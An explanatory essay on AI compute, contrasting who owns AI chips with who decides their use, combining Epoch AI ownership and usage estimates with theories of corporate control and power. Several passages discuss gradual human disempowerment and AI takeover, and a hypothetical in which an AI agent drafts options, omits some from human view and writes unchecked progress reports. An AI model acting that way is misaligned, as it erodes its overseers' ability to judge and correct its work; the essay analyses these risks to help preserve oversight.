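# Ownership of compute versus decisions over how compute is allocated and used

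## How a chip comes to run a job, and who decides at each step

Compute is the computing capacity on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI): specialized chips, the data centers that house them, and the cloud capacity that customers rent in someone else's data center. Every AI system needs it, and a handful of very large companies own most of it. Measuring who owns compute is therefore a natural way to gauge how much influence people keep over an economy in which AI does more and more of the work. Whether people stay in charge because they and their companies own the chips depends on what happens between the purchase of a chip and the start of a job.

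### Chips, data centers and their uses

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work a neural network requires. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, such as the H100, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A data center supplies thousands of these chips with electricity, cooling and fast connections so they can work together on one problem.

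Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, and a large training run can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. AI companies also use a lot of compute for research, mostly on smaller experiments that never reach a customer. All of these are workloads, which are jobs or standing services that occupy chips.

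The company that runs a workload doesn't have to own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI (*AI Chip Users*, 2026).

Because chips differ in speed, a plain count of them would mislead. For Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion set of estimates, the group converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e):

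H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Peak speed here means the most 8-bit arithmetic operations a chip can perform in a second, or 16-bit operations if the chip has no 8-bit mode. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures capacity, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one.

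According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100e when Epoch AI released *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* on January 8, 2026. The hardware needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

### Seven decisions about one cluster

This section follows a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each equivalent to one H100. It would make up less than 0.1% of that stock, cost several hundred million dollars and draw about 14 megawatts, roughly half for the chips and half for everything around them. The buyer is a fictional hyperscaler, one of the few firms with very large data center fleets, that rents out chips and also has its own AI lab. Practice differs between firms, but the order of decisions is fairly general.

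The company first has to buy the cluster. The board approves the capital budget, the chief executive and finance chief decide how much of it goes to chips, and purchasing staff negotiate with the chipmaker. Demand forecasts from software inform these decisions. Epoch AI notes that outside investors or the data center's developer sometimes own part of the asset, so it may have more than one owner.

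The hyperscaler may then lease the chips to customers. If an outside AI developer wants 4,000 chips for several years, senior executives and lawyers on both sides negotiate the contract. A small customer who wants eight chips for an afternoon orders them on a web page, and software accepts the order without anyone at the hyperscaler reviewing it. In both cases, the customer makes most of the later decisions about the chips. Epoch AI still attributes the chips to the hyperscaler because its figures track ownership, not use.

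That leaves 6,000 chips to divide among the hyperscaler's own divisions. The chief executive and a few senior colleagues decide the split, because the divisions want the same chips for different purposes. Epoch AI describes Google's compute as split among Google DeepMind, other internal uses, and cloud customers. The other internal uses include the systems that choose which advertisements and videos people see. Those systems earn a lot of money now, whereas a research lab is mostly expected to earn it later. In this example, the lab gets 3,500 chips and the products get 2,500.

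Inside the lab, research leaders and infrastructure managers set quotas, which limit how much compute each team may use, usually at a stated priority. One team might get 2,000 chips to train the next large model, another 800 for experiments, and a third the remaining 700 to test models and serve them to colleagues. People negotiate these quotas, and software then enforces them.

Now a researcher on the 800-chip team wants 64 chips overnight. Initiating a workload means proposing or launching it, and authorizing it means approving it while having the power to refuse. A job this small often gets no separate approval. Software admits it after checking that the researcher has permission and the team has quota left. Any human approval came earlier, when somebody granted the quota, and it covered an amount of compute rather than a particular experiment. By contrast, senior people will normally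 argue about a two-month training run on 2,000 chips before it goes ahead. Initiation is also shifting from researchers to AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. An agent can write an experiment and submit it in the researcher's place.

Once the system admits a job, software called a scheduler picks which machines will run it and when it will start. The scheduler also preempts, or interrupts, a job when one with higher priority needs the capacity. Engineers wrote the priority rules and can override them, but ordinarily no person chooses which job is interrupted.

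Finally, the job stops, usually because it has finished. Software ends some jobs early when they exceed a time limit or a machine fails. The researcher may cancel an experiment that is going badly, and an engineer on call or an executive can order a halt. A service that answers customers' requests runs until somebody withdraws it. On the 4,000 leased chips, the tenant stops its own jobs, and the hyperscaler can cut the tenant off only as the contract allows.

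Software already makes nearly all of these decisions by number, because a company buys a cluster once and may schedule thousands of jobs on it in a day. People still make the decisions that involve the most chips. It is harder to tell from an organization chart how much control those people have. An executive may have the formal authority to refuse a training run but lack real authority over it if everyone who understands the proposal has already made the decision.

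### Gradual disempowerment and the property reply

Human-owned compute is worth counting for two reasons, even though ownership is only the start of this chain. First, if AI replaces human labor, factories, data centers and other physical capital matter more relative to human effort. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* starts from this idea (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any work a person can). Second, researchers can estimate chip ownership from sales and company accounts, whereas few outsiders see quotas.

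*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) fully sets out the worry that makes such counts matter. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. The first is that people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems need people, since firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to pay for labor and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of it, so people are on both sides of most transactions.

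If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of hold weaken, even if no AI system plots to weaken them. A firm that insists on human review of every decision loses business to one that does not, and each manager who hands over a decision may be acting sensibly. Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy in one place can do damage in another. A government that taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income no longer depends on their work, so it has less reason to listen to them. They compare it to a state that lives on oil revenue.

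Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but gives the usual reply that people will still own the machines and other capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition could drive those wages down to running costs, since more compute means more AI workers, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson expects economic power to become concentrated in the small fraction of people who own most of the capital, which would be bad but different from everyone losing it.

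In an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize proposes a bolder version, in which AI systems own property themselves. Assadi argues that this would give them a stake in the security of property in general, so they would leave alone even humans who only lived off their investments. Assadi notes that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize everything in Alaska, and that one reason they don't is that each would worry about being next. Weaker AI systems would reason the same way about humans, knowing that better systems will one day make them obsolete too.

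Filan was not persuaded by the analogy. Alaskans do useful work and resemble their neighbors, while humans in this scenario produce nothing, so AI systems could easily single them out as useless. Assadi's answer depends on AI systems expecting to become useless themselves. They might expect this if progress continues and older systems cannot simply upgrade, but that makes the answer rely heavily on a forecast.

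The reply also has a less exotic precedent in existing welfare systems. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) note that practically every rich country already makes large transfers to people whose labor has little market value, above all the elderly. They see no law of nature preventing this from continuing indefinitely.

The best-known historical objection is the fate of the landed aristocracy. Beren (2024) notes in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, and lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Their wealth was in land, while growth came from factories and railways. This can happen even if new entrants capture only a small fraction of the capital in each round of growth. If that fraction is *f*, the original owners' share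 after *n* rounds is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The share falls by half in 69 rounds if *f* is 1 percent, and in about seven if *f* is 10 percent.

The aristocrats, though, lost out to people who could already own property. For the parallel to hold, AI systems would have to acquire capital, and Davidson sees no competitive pressure that would push society to allow it. Davidson also expects people to have capable AI advisers to invest for them, which the aristocrats did not have. That advantage depends on the advisers being loyal and property law being enforced. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, describes many property rights as rows in a database that a state stands ready to enforce. Assuming that property rights will be stable therefore means assuming a good deal about the state, which is one of the institutions in question.

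Distinguishing welfare from influence resolves some of this disagreement. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, uses "incapacitation" for the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves, and "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Bales was writing about AI seizing power, but the terms also fit the slow case. Secure property protects people fairly well against incapacitation but much less against disenfranchisement. Beren thinks people could live in great abundance while their share of the economy shrank toward zero.

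Trammell and Ho make a similar distinction when they rank schemes for sharing wealth by how much control over capital each gives citizens. A basic income gives very little, and shares with voting rights give more. The scheme that gives the most, which they propose partly as a thought experiment, is machinery with a switch that lets its individual owner redirect it or shut it down. In the imaginary cluster, such a switch would let the owner stop a job directly, a decision in which shareholders today have no part.

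### Two gaps

Arguments about ownership and control often conflate the gap between the many people who own firms and the few who direct them with the gap between people and AI systems. Beren discusses both. Investors already have little control compared with managers, who know and care more about the firm than someone with small stakes in a thousand companies. Investors would have even less control if AI systems ran the firm, acting faster than any investor could follow.

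A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Gradual Disempowerment* wrote that they had very little idea what the companies in their portfolio were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of it either, yet those companies serve their shareholders reasonably well. This is true, and it shows that owners can benefit without deciding anything, as long as whoever does decide has reasons to look after them.

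The cluster shows how a measure can detect one gap and miss the other. Suppose the hyperscaler's founder buys out the pension funds and small shareholders, and starts personally setting every quota and approving every large job. Power has moved from many people to one, but the count of human-owned compute is still 10,000 H100e, and the share of jobs with human approval may even have risen. Only a measure of how widely the shares are spread, or of how many people make the decisions, would detect the change.

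Now suppose that the shareholders and executives stay the same, but the lab lets AI agents propose its experiments and other software approve them, within a budget that nobody reviews. Humans still own 10,000 H100e of compute, and the shares are as widely held as before. This time the change would appear in records of who started and who approved each workload. Davidson describes the extreme case, an owner who makes no decisions and keeps up with the competition by letting AI systems make as much money as they can without oversight.

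Davidson does not regard a fall in human approvals as a loss of human influence in itself, because AI systems that faithfully pursue what their owners want might get the owners more of it than they could get by deciding for themselves. His case against gradual disempowerment is weakest where the systems are slightly unfaithful and keep making decisions in people's names that fail to serve them. But even perfectly faithful systems would not close the gap in power between people. The essay *Extreme power concentration* starts from the premise that AI reliably does what its operators want, and warns that those operators would then need the rest of humanity much less.

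## What theories of firms and of power say about owning and deciding

Lawyers and economists noticed long before AI that people can own a business without directing it. Berle and Means (1932), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, compared investors in large corporations to factory workers. An investor who buys shares gives up the direction of their wealth, much as a worker who took a factory job gave up the direction of their labor, and may end up merely collecting "the wages of capital."

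### Shareholders and managers

Means (1931) had already published fuller statistics for the book in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. The paper defines ownership as having an interest in an enterprise, and so expecting to benefit from it, control as having power over it, and management as acting on its behalf. In practice, control usually means the power to choose most of the board of directors. A child who inherits a company has a large interest in it but almost no power over it, and the reverse is true of the child's guardian.

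Means's clearest case was the Pennsylvania Railroad. At the end of 1929, its largest shareholder held 0.34 percent of the stock, and the 20 largest together held 2.7 percent. No director or officer held as much as 0.1 percent. A small shareholder could vote at the annual meeting without affecting the result, not vote, or sign a proxy that gave the vote to a committee. Since the managers appointed the committee, they could more or less choose their own successors.

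Means classified 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance as controlled by their managers. Those companies held 58 percent of the group's wealth. People who owned at least half the stock controlled only 11 percent of the companies and 6 percent of the wealth. In most of the rest, someone held control through a large minority stake or a legal device. In 1929, for example, Cities Service, a utility company, sold a million special shares for a dollar each. These shares carried 27 percent of the votes, which was enough in practice to control about a billion dollars of assets because so many people held the other shares.

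These figures are rough. Means had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies and pieced together information on the rest from newspapers and Wall Street talk. The line between minority and management control, at about 20 percent of the stock, was also a judgment, and moving it would change the 44 percent but not the 11 percent.

Dispersed owners can still remove a manager, but doing so is expensive. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 percent of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman to resign, and the chairman refused. Rockefeller then wrote to the other shareholders, hired eminent lawyers and won 59 percent of all the votes. Means doubted that someone with less money and prestige could have done it.

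Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, explain that Berle and Means's main fear about separating ownership from control was theft. A manager who wastes a dollar of company money on prestige may get only a few cents' worth of enjoyment, so a modest shareholding is enough to deter this waste. But a manager who pockets the dollar keeps all of it, and Berle and Means thought only the law could prevent that. Later economists, led by Michael Jensen and William Meckling in 1976, put more trust in incentive pay, lenders and hostile takeovers. During the 1980s, 143 of the Fortune 500 companies lost their independence. Ma and Shleifer observe that investors have usually got their money back, often with a handsome return.

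However, good returns are weak evidence of shareholders' influence. Jensen later saw excessive growth as the main problem, because managers enjoy running something big, and a data center program gives them plenty of room to expand. Shareholders might profit from such a program even if they would have chosen a smaller one.

### The case for counting owners

A rival tradition in economics makes ownership and control nearly the same thing by definition. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) start from the fact that it is hard to write a contract that covers every eventuality. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, and the book then sells unexpectedly well. If the contract doesn't cover a second print run, whoever owns the press decides whether to have one. Grossman and Hart define owning an asset as holding the residual control rights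 over it, which are the rights to decide every use that the owner has not signed away and that nobody has taken by force.

Residual rights matter most when the future is hard to describe, so they deserve attention in the case of AI chips. In the imaginary cluster, the tenant decides what to train on its 4,000 chips because the lease gives it that right. If it wants to do something the lease doesn't mention, such as sublet idle hours to another developer, the hyperscaler can refuse or charge for permission. The hyperscaler's residual control is therefore limited to what the lease doesn't cover.

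Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership as a single right, the right to exclude others from the asset. They illustrate its effects with an example about a yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to one rich passenger and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, all three must later agree how to divide the 240. The chef expects a third, or 80, which is less than the 100 it would take to learn the cuisine, and so doesn't learn it. If the passenger owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef bargains with the passenger alone, expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine.

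Nobody gives the chef an order in either version. The owner's power works through what the chef expects to happen later, so a record of who proposed and approved each meal would miss it. Similarly, a developer could hesitate to write software that runs on only one hyperscaler's hardware if that company can later cut off access or raise the price. An AI agent has a comparable motive only if it wants future access to the chips and its behavior now affects its chances of getting it, and Hart and Moore's argument gives no reason to assume either condition.

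Grossman and Hart also say little about the separation of ownership from control that Berle and Means studied. They treat the shareholders as a group that has control and delegates it to the board. That is reasonable for explaining why one firm buys another, but it only identifies the firm that controls the chips. It doesn't show who decides inside that firm. Hart and Moore do separate the right to control an asset from the right to its profits, which often go together but need not. For example, a pension fund with a few shares in a hyperscaler has a claim on the profits but very little control.

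Another objection, from *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership*, is that this line of work implicitly assumes owners can perfectly enforce their residual rights. Assets have many attributes, measuring them costs money, and other people can capture the ones that nobody measures. A chip's electricity use is easy to meter, but the purpose of a calculation is much harder to establish. An owner may therefore have the right to forbid a use and never learn that it is happening.

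### Formal authority and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. They accept that ownership can give someone formal authority, but argue that real authority depends on who knows what. Their examples of people with more formal than real authority include shareholders facing a board and top executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

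In their model, a principal (a chief executive, say) and an agent (a division manager) can carry out at most one project. There are at least three candidates, which look identical until somebody investigates, and some are bad enough that picking one at random would be worse than doing nothing. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does with probability *e*. Each can raise that probability by working harder. The principal has the formal authority.

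An informed principal simply picks the best project. If only the agent is informed, the agent recommends a favorite and the principal accepts, because the favorite is still better on average than nothing. The agent therefore decides with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*

and no project goes ahead with probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*). The principal's own favorite is worth *B* to the principal, while the agent's favorite is worth *αB* on average. The number *α*, which lies above 0 and can be as high as 1, measures how well their interests match. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the principal can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. The table holds *e* at 0.9.

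| *E* | Principal decides | Agent decides | No project | Principal's payoff if *α* = 1 | Principal's payoff if *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.99*B* | 0.945*B* |
| 0.1 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 0.91*B* | 0.505*B* |
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.90*B* | 0.45*B* |

When the principal's understanding falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the agent's share of the decisions rises from 9 percent to 81 percent, while the principal's legal rights stay the same. An owner who no longer follows what the chips are doing would still sign off on every project and could refuse any of them, but would have no basis for telling a good proposal from a mediocre one.

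The payoff columns bear on Davidson's point that faithful AI systems might serve their owners better than the owners could serve themselves. If interests match perfectly, the loss of understanding reduces the principal's payoff by only 0.08*B*, which may well be less than the principal would give up to stay informed. At *α* = 0.5, the reduction is 0.44*B*. Decisions shift to the agent by the same amount in both cases, so counting who makes them does not measure the principal's loss.

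Holding *e* fixed probably understates the shift. An agent's reward for investigating is proportional to 1 − *E*, since the work is wasted whenever the principal makes the choice alone. If *E* drops from 0.9 to 0.1, that reward becomes nine times as large, and the agent works harder. The principal also responds to the agent. Being informed is worth *B*(1 − *αe*) to the principal, which shrinks as the agent becomes more capable or better aligned. With *α* = 1, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that value from 0.5*B* to 0.1*B*. Owners may therefore sensibly stop trying to understand their chips because the systems proposing the work have become good at it.

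Aghion and Tirole identify other conditions that give subordinates more real authority. A superior with many subordinates has less time for each, and one who must decide quickly makes only a cursory check. They also show that a firm does best when the superior is somewhat overloaded, because subordinates work harder when they expect to be overruled less often. If an AI agent prepares its proposals just as thoroughly however often a person rejects them, this benefit disappears, and the owner of a cluster has more reason to supervise AI agents closely than human staff. However, the number and speed of the agents' proposals make close supervision harder.

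An uninformed principal can sometimes keep some control. Aghion and Tirole note that formal authority collapses completely only under their assumption that the agent's favorite project never harms the principal. If one of the possible projects would harm the principal, and the agent can supply evidence that the principal can check, the principal can withhold approval until the agent shows that the proposed project isn't the harmful one. Similarly, an executive who cannot judge which experiment is best could insist on proof that the proposed experiment isn't one of a few forbidden kinds.

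They also describe an arrangement in which the agent starts work without permission and the principal may stop it later. Stopping work already under way causes a loss, so the principal intervenes only when carrying on would cause a greater one. A quota of 800 chips works in much the same way. The researchers launch what they like, and a manager steps in if something is going badly enough to justify stopping it.

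### Four steps in a decision

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, ask why companies run by people who own little of them survive at all. Their answer depends on dividing a decision into four steps:

- initiation, in which somebody proposes a use of resources;
- ratification, in which somebody chooses which proposals will go ahead;
- implementation, in which somebody carries out the chosen proposals;
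- monitoring, in which somebody measures how well the people responsible have done and rewards them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen group initiation with implementation as "decision management" and ratification with monitoring as "decision control." In a large organization, detailed knowledge is scattered among many employees and hard to pass on, so it makes sense for those who have it to propose projects and carry them out. But they bear little of the gain or loss, which falls mostly on the shareholders, so they may favor projects that suit themselves. Having other people ratify and monitor the projects limits this. Accountants follow the same principle when they advise that the person who sends out bills should not record the payments.

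The separation is less useful where the decision makers are also the owners. Shopkeepers can handle all four steps themselves because they bear the losses from their mistakes. In large organizations whose decision makers lack this incentive, Fama and Jensen find broadly similar arrangements across industrial corporations, mutual funds, nonprofits and big accounting partnerships, usually with a board at the top that can dismiss the managers. They infer from this that organizations without the separation tend to lose out to competitors. The inference is plausible, but it dates from a time when a person could read most of the important proposals.

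In the cluster, the researcher who wants 64 chips overnight both initiates and implements the experiment, and the quota replaces ratification. Control over a particular experiment then depends almost entirely on monitoring, so if nobody examines the results, nobody exercises decision control over that job.

If one AI system proposed jobs and another approved them, a log would record two parties. But Fama and Jensen's argument requires the approver to have its own reasons to refuse. They say outside directors have such reasons because a scandal would damage their reputations elsewhere. Two copies of the same model have no separate careers and are likely to share the same blind spots.

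### Proposals that never arrive

Political scientists disagreed over a similar measurement problem. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl tested whether a small elite ran New Haven, Connecticut, by examining actual decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Dahl counted people as influential if their proposals succeeded or if they blocked someone else's. Different people were influential in each area, and Dahl concluded that the city had no single ruling group.

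Dahl's method suits compute well because companies argue over chips. A researcher with access to the meeting minutes could list every large request in a year and record who made it and who won. The results might differ by subject in a hyperscaler too, with the head of research usually prevailing on training runs and the head of cloud sales on long leases.

A year later Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz published an objection in *Two Faces of Power*, which Stone (2006) describes as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist. They agreed that people who win an open argument have power, but said the same of people who keep an argument from starting. Values, institutions and procedures can confine public debate to questions that don't threaten the people already in charge. A study that begins with the proposals people made will then find plenty of healthy competition over those questions.

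Inside an AI lab, the request form could have this effect. If its only categories are training, product testing and customer service, a team that wants 1,000 chips to look for dangerous behavior in a model may never apply. An AI agent that drafts the list of candidate experiments has the same kind of influence, even if a person makes every final choice. Nobody can count events that never happened, but researchers can count some of their traces, such as requests that software rejected before anyone read them, options that appeared in earlier drafts but were later dropped, and changes to the rules about who may request compute.

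### One training run under six approaches

Suppose the company's founder holds a majority of the votes. An AI agent at the lab draws up ten possible uses for 2,000 chips over two months and recommends one. The head of research has an hour to consider the recommendation, follows little of the technical argument and approves it. The agent launches the run and writes the weekly progress reports, which nobody checks.

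| Approach | What to count | Who has power over this run |
|---|---|---|
| Berle and Means | Votes held by the largest shareholders, and who chooses the directors | The founder |
| Grossman and Hart; Hart and Moore | Chips by owner, minus the rights that contracts give to others | The company |
| Aghion and Tirole | Approvals by someone who understood enough to choose differently | The agent |
| Fama and Jensen | Runs in which separate parties manage and control the decision | The head of research at approval, the agent afterward |
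| Dahl | Proposals that each party got through or blocked | The agent, whose proposal succeeded |
| Bachrach and Baratz | Options that never reached the head of research, and who excluded them | The agent, within limits that others set |

Some of these answers are compatible because they concern different levels. The founder can replace the head of research, and the company can shut everyone out of the building, whatever the agent has arranged. The theories disagree about how much such powers are worth to somebody who doesn't understand the run. An owner needs no technical knowledge to use Hart and Moore's right to exclude. But Aghion and Tirole's argument suggests that a principal who can choose only between the agent's project and no project will normally take the project. As the agent's work becomes more valuable, the owner loses more by refusing it, so the owner's unused right constrains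 the agent less.

Refusals are the hardest evidence to interpret. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate, but warn that subordinates don't bother to make proposals they expect to be rejected. Suppose the head of research rejected none of the 40 large runs the agent proposed last year. The agent may have learned exactly what the head of research wants and proposed only that, in which case human influence is strong. Or the head of research may have been unable to judge any of the 40. Dahl's tally would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, one would have to find out what the agent left off its lists and why, or slip in a proposal that an informed person ought to reject.

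## Estimates of who owns AI chips and who uses them

Researchers outside an AI company can't see the proposals it rejects, but they can estimate how many chips it has bought. Chipmakers publish their revenue, large buyers publish their capital spending, and market analysts estimate who buys from whom. In April 2026, Epoch AI used this evidence to build a dataset of chip owners. In September, it released a second dataset on how much compute five leading developers were using. The largest owners and the largest users are often different companies. OpenAI probably used more compute than any of the other four developers at the end of 2025, but it owned almost none.

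### From chip sales to owners

For the owners dataset, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from the maker's revenue and reported prices. It then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia makes most of the world's AI compute and doesn't publish what each customer buys, but it does disclose the approximate share of its data center revenue that comes from its largest cloud customers, which has usually been about half in recent years.

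Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates of how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from individual customers. For 2024, the estimates for Meta averaged 9.5 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. Data center products brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and Epoch AI assumed that Meta bought only those products. Meta's share of data center revenue was therefore 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11 percent.

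Analysts had published much less about 2025, so Epoch AI used capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending even though that spending was growing fast, presumably because of AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13 percent. It also adjusted the other hyperscalers' shares until the totals agreed with Nvidia's quarterly statements.

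A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because big customers pay less. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, their revenue share understates their share of chips by the factor

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at one half and *d* between 5 and 10 percent, hyperscalers get 3 to 6 percent more chips than their revenue share implies.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives them ranges and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input and calculates the result. The headline figure is the median result, and the published interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results. Two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly clear which company owns more, because an error in Nvidia's total sales would push both estimates in the same direction.

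Epoch AI used different methods for other chips and some owners. It credited all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. For AMD, a smaller rival of Nvidia, it relied on one research firm's estimate that Meta and Microsoft bought about 80 percent of AMD's main AI chip in 2024, which it treated as a high-end figure. For CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, it estimated about 852,000 H100e from the electrical capacity of the company's data centers. It grouped Chinese companies together.

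Epoch AI says its dataset is meant to describe which companies "control the world's AI compute," but it assigns ownership informally and warns readers not to use the figures for financial analysis. Its meaning of "control" is close to Grossman and Hart's, except that the dataset doesn't subtract the rights that owners have signed away in leases.

### Five companies and a corrected total

Epoch AI currently estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost 4 million of that. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American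 hyperscalers.

An earlier post by Epoch AI gave lower figures of about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent, because it counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle's name and once in the "Other" category. This inflated the world total by about a million H100e, and Epoch AI (2026) corrected the error on April 15. The corrected total is about 20 million H100e, and 71 percent of that is 14.2 million. Dividing 14.2 million by the uncorrected total of 21 million gives 68 percent, which is consistent with the earlier figure of about two-thirds.

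The mistake changed the estimate by about three percentage points, which is too little to undermine the finding that ownership is concentrated, and the share was rising in both versions. But a simulation can't account for such errors, so the true uncertainty is somewhat wider than the intervals. Individual inputs have changed much more. In March 2026, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own figures.

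Estimates of ownership also depend on the unit used, and an H100e reflects only a chip's peak arithmetic speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. Companies own different mixes of chips, so their estimated shares would probably shift somewhat under the new index.

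### What five developers use

The users dataset covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now owned by SpaceX). The table gives the estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
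| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX |

The figure for SpaceXAI is slightly higher than the 615,000 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which announced the dataset. The other figures match apart from rounding.

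The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported because OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity it was using: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts gigawatts into chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales. Its separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending was 1.64 million H100e, close to the main figure. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allowed for a larger error here because a competitor's estimate may be biased.

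In this dataset, a developer "uses" chips if they are running and available to it, whether or not they are busy. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic don't measure quite the same thing, because they differ in how they treat chips that cloud companies use to sell access to a developer's models. The chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI can't simply move them to research, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figure probably leaves them out. Anthropic pays for the equivalent chips at its cloud partners, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's figure, where they probably make up about 10 percent.

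The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world's compute depends on how long new chips take to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million would have been running if installation took three months. On that assumption, the five developers had about 38 percent of the running compute. With a six-month delay, only 12 million would have been running and the developers' share would be close to half, although the longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. The rest went to smaller AI companies, freely downloadable models, recommendation systems, robotics, biology and many other uses.

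### How Google's 5 million becomes DeepMind's 1.6 million

Google is the best case for comparing the two datasets because it appears in one as a chip owner and in the other as the parent of an AI lab, DeepMind. The calculation starts with the chips Google owned at the end of 2025, subtracts those not yet running, and estimates how much of the remainder served DeepMind. DeepMind's share includes the chips used to answer requests to its Gemini models.

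| Quantity | Median | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned (H100e) | 1.23 million | 0.95–1.58 million | Estimate from Nvidia's revenue and analysts' customer shares |
| TPUs owned (H100e) | 3.73 million | 3.07–4.55 million | Estimate from chip sales |
| All chips owned (H100e) | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | Sum |
| Share in operation | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed delay of six weeks to six months |
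| Chips in operation (H100e) | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million | Product |
| Google Cloud's share | 50% | 45–55% | Statement by Alphabet's finance chief |
| DeepMind's share of the cloud half | 35% | 20–61% | Guess from indirect evidence |
| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% | Guess from indirect evidence |
| DeepMind's share of the whole | 46% | 32–67% | Weighted average |
| DeepMind's compute (H100e) | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Product |

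DeepMind appears in the cloud half because Google Cloud sells Gemini to businesses. Its overall share is

(0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

and 46 percent of 3.42 million is about 1.57 million. The table has 1.58 million because each row is the median of its own simulated results, and medians don't multiply exactly.

Only one input about how Google divides its compute comes from the company itself. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that about half of its machine learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025, but didn't say whether it measured that share in electricity, dollars or computing power.

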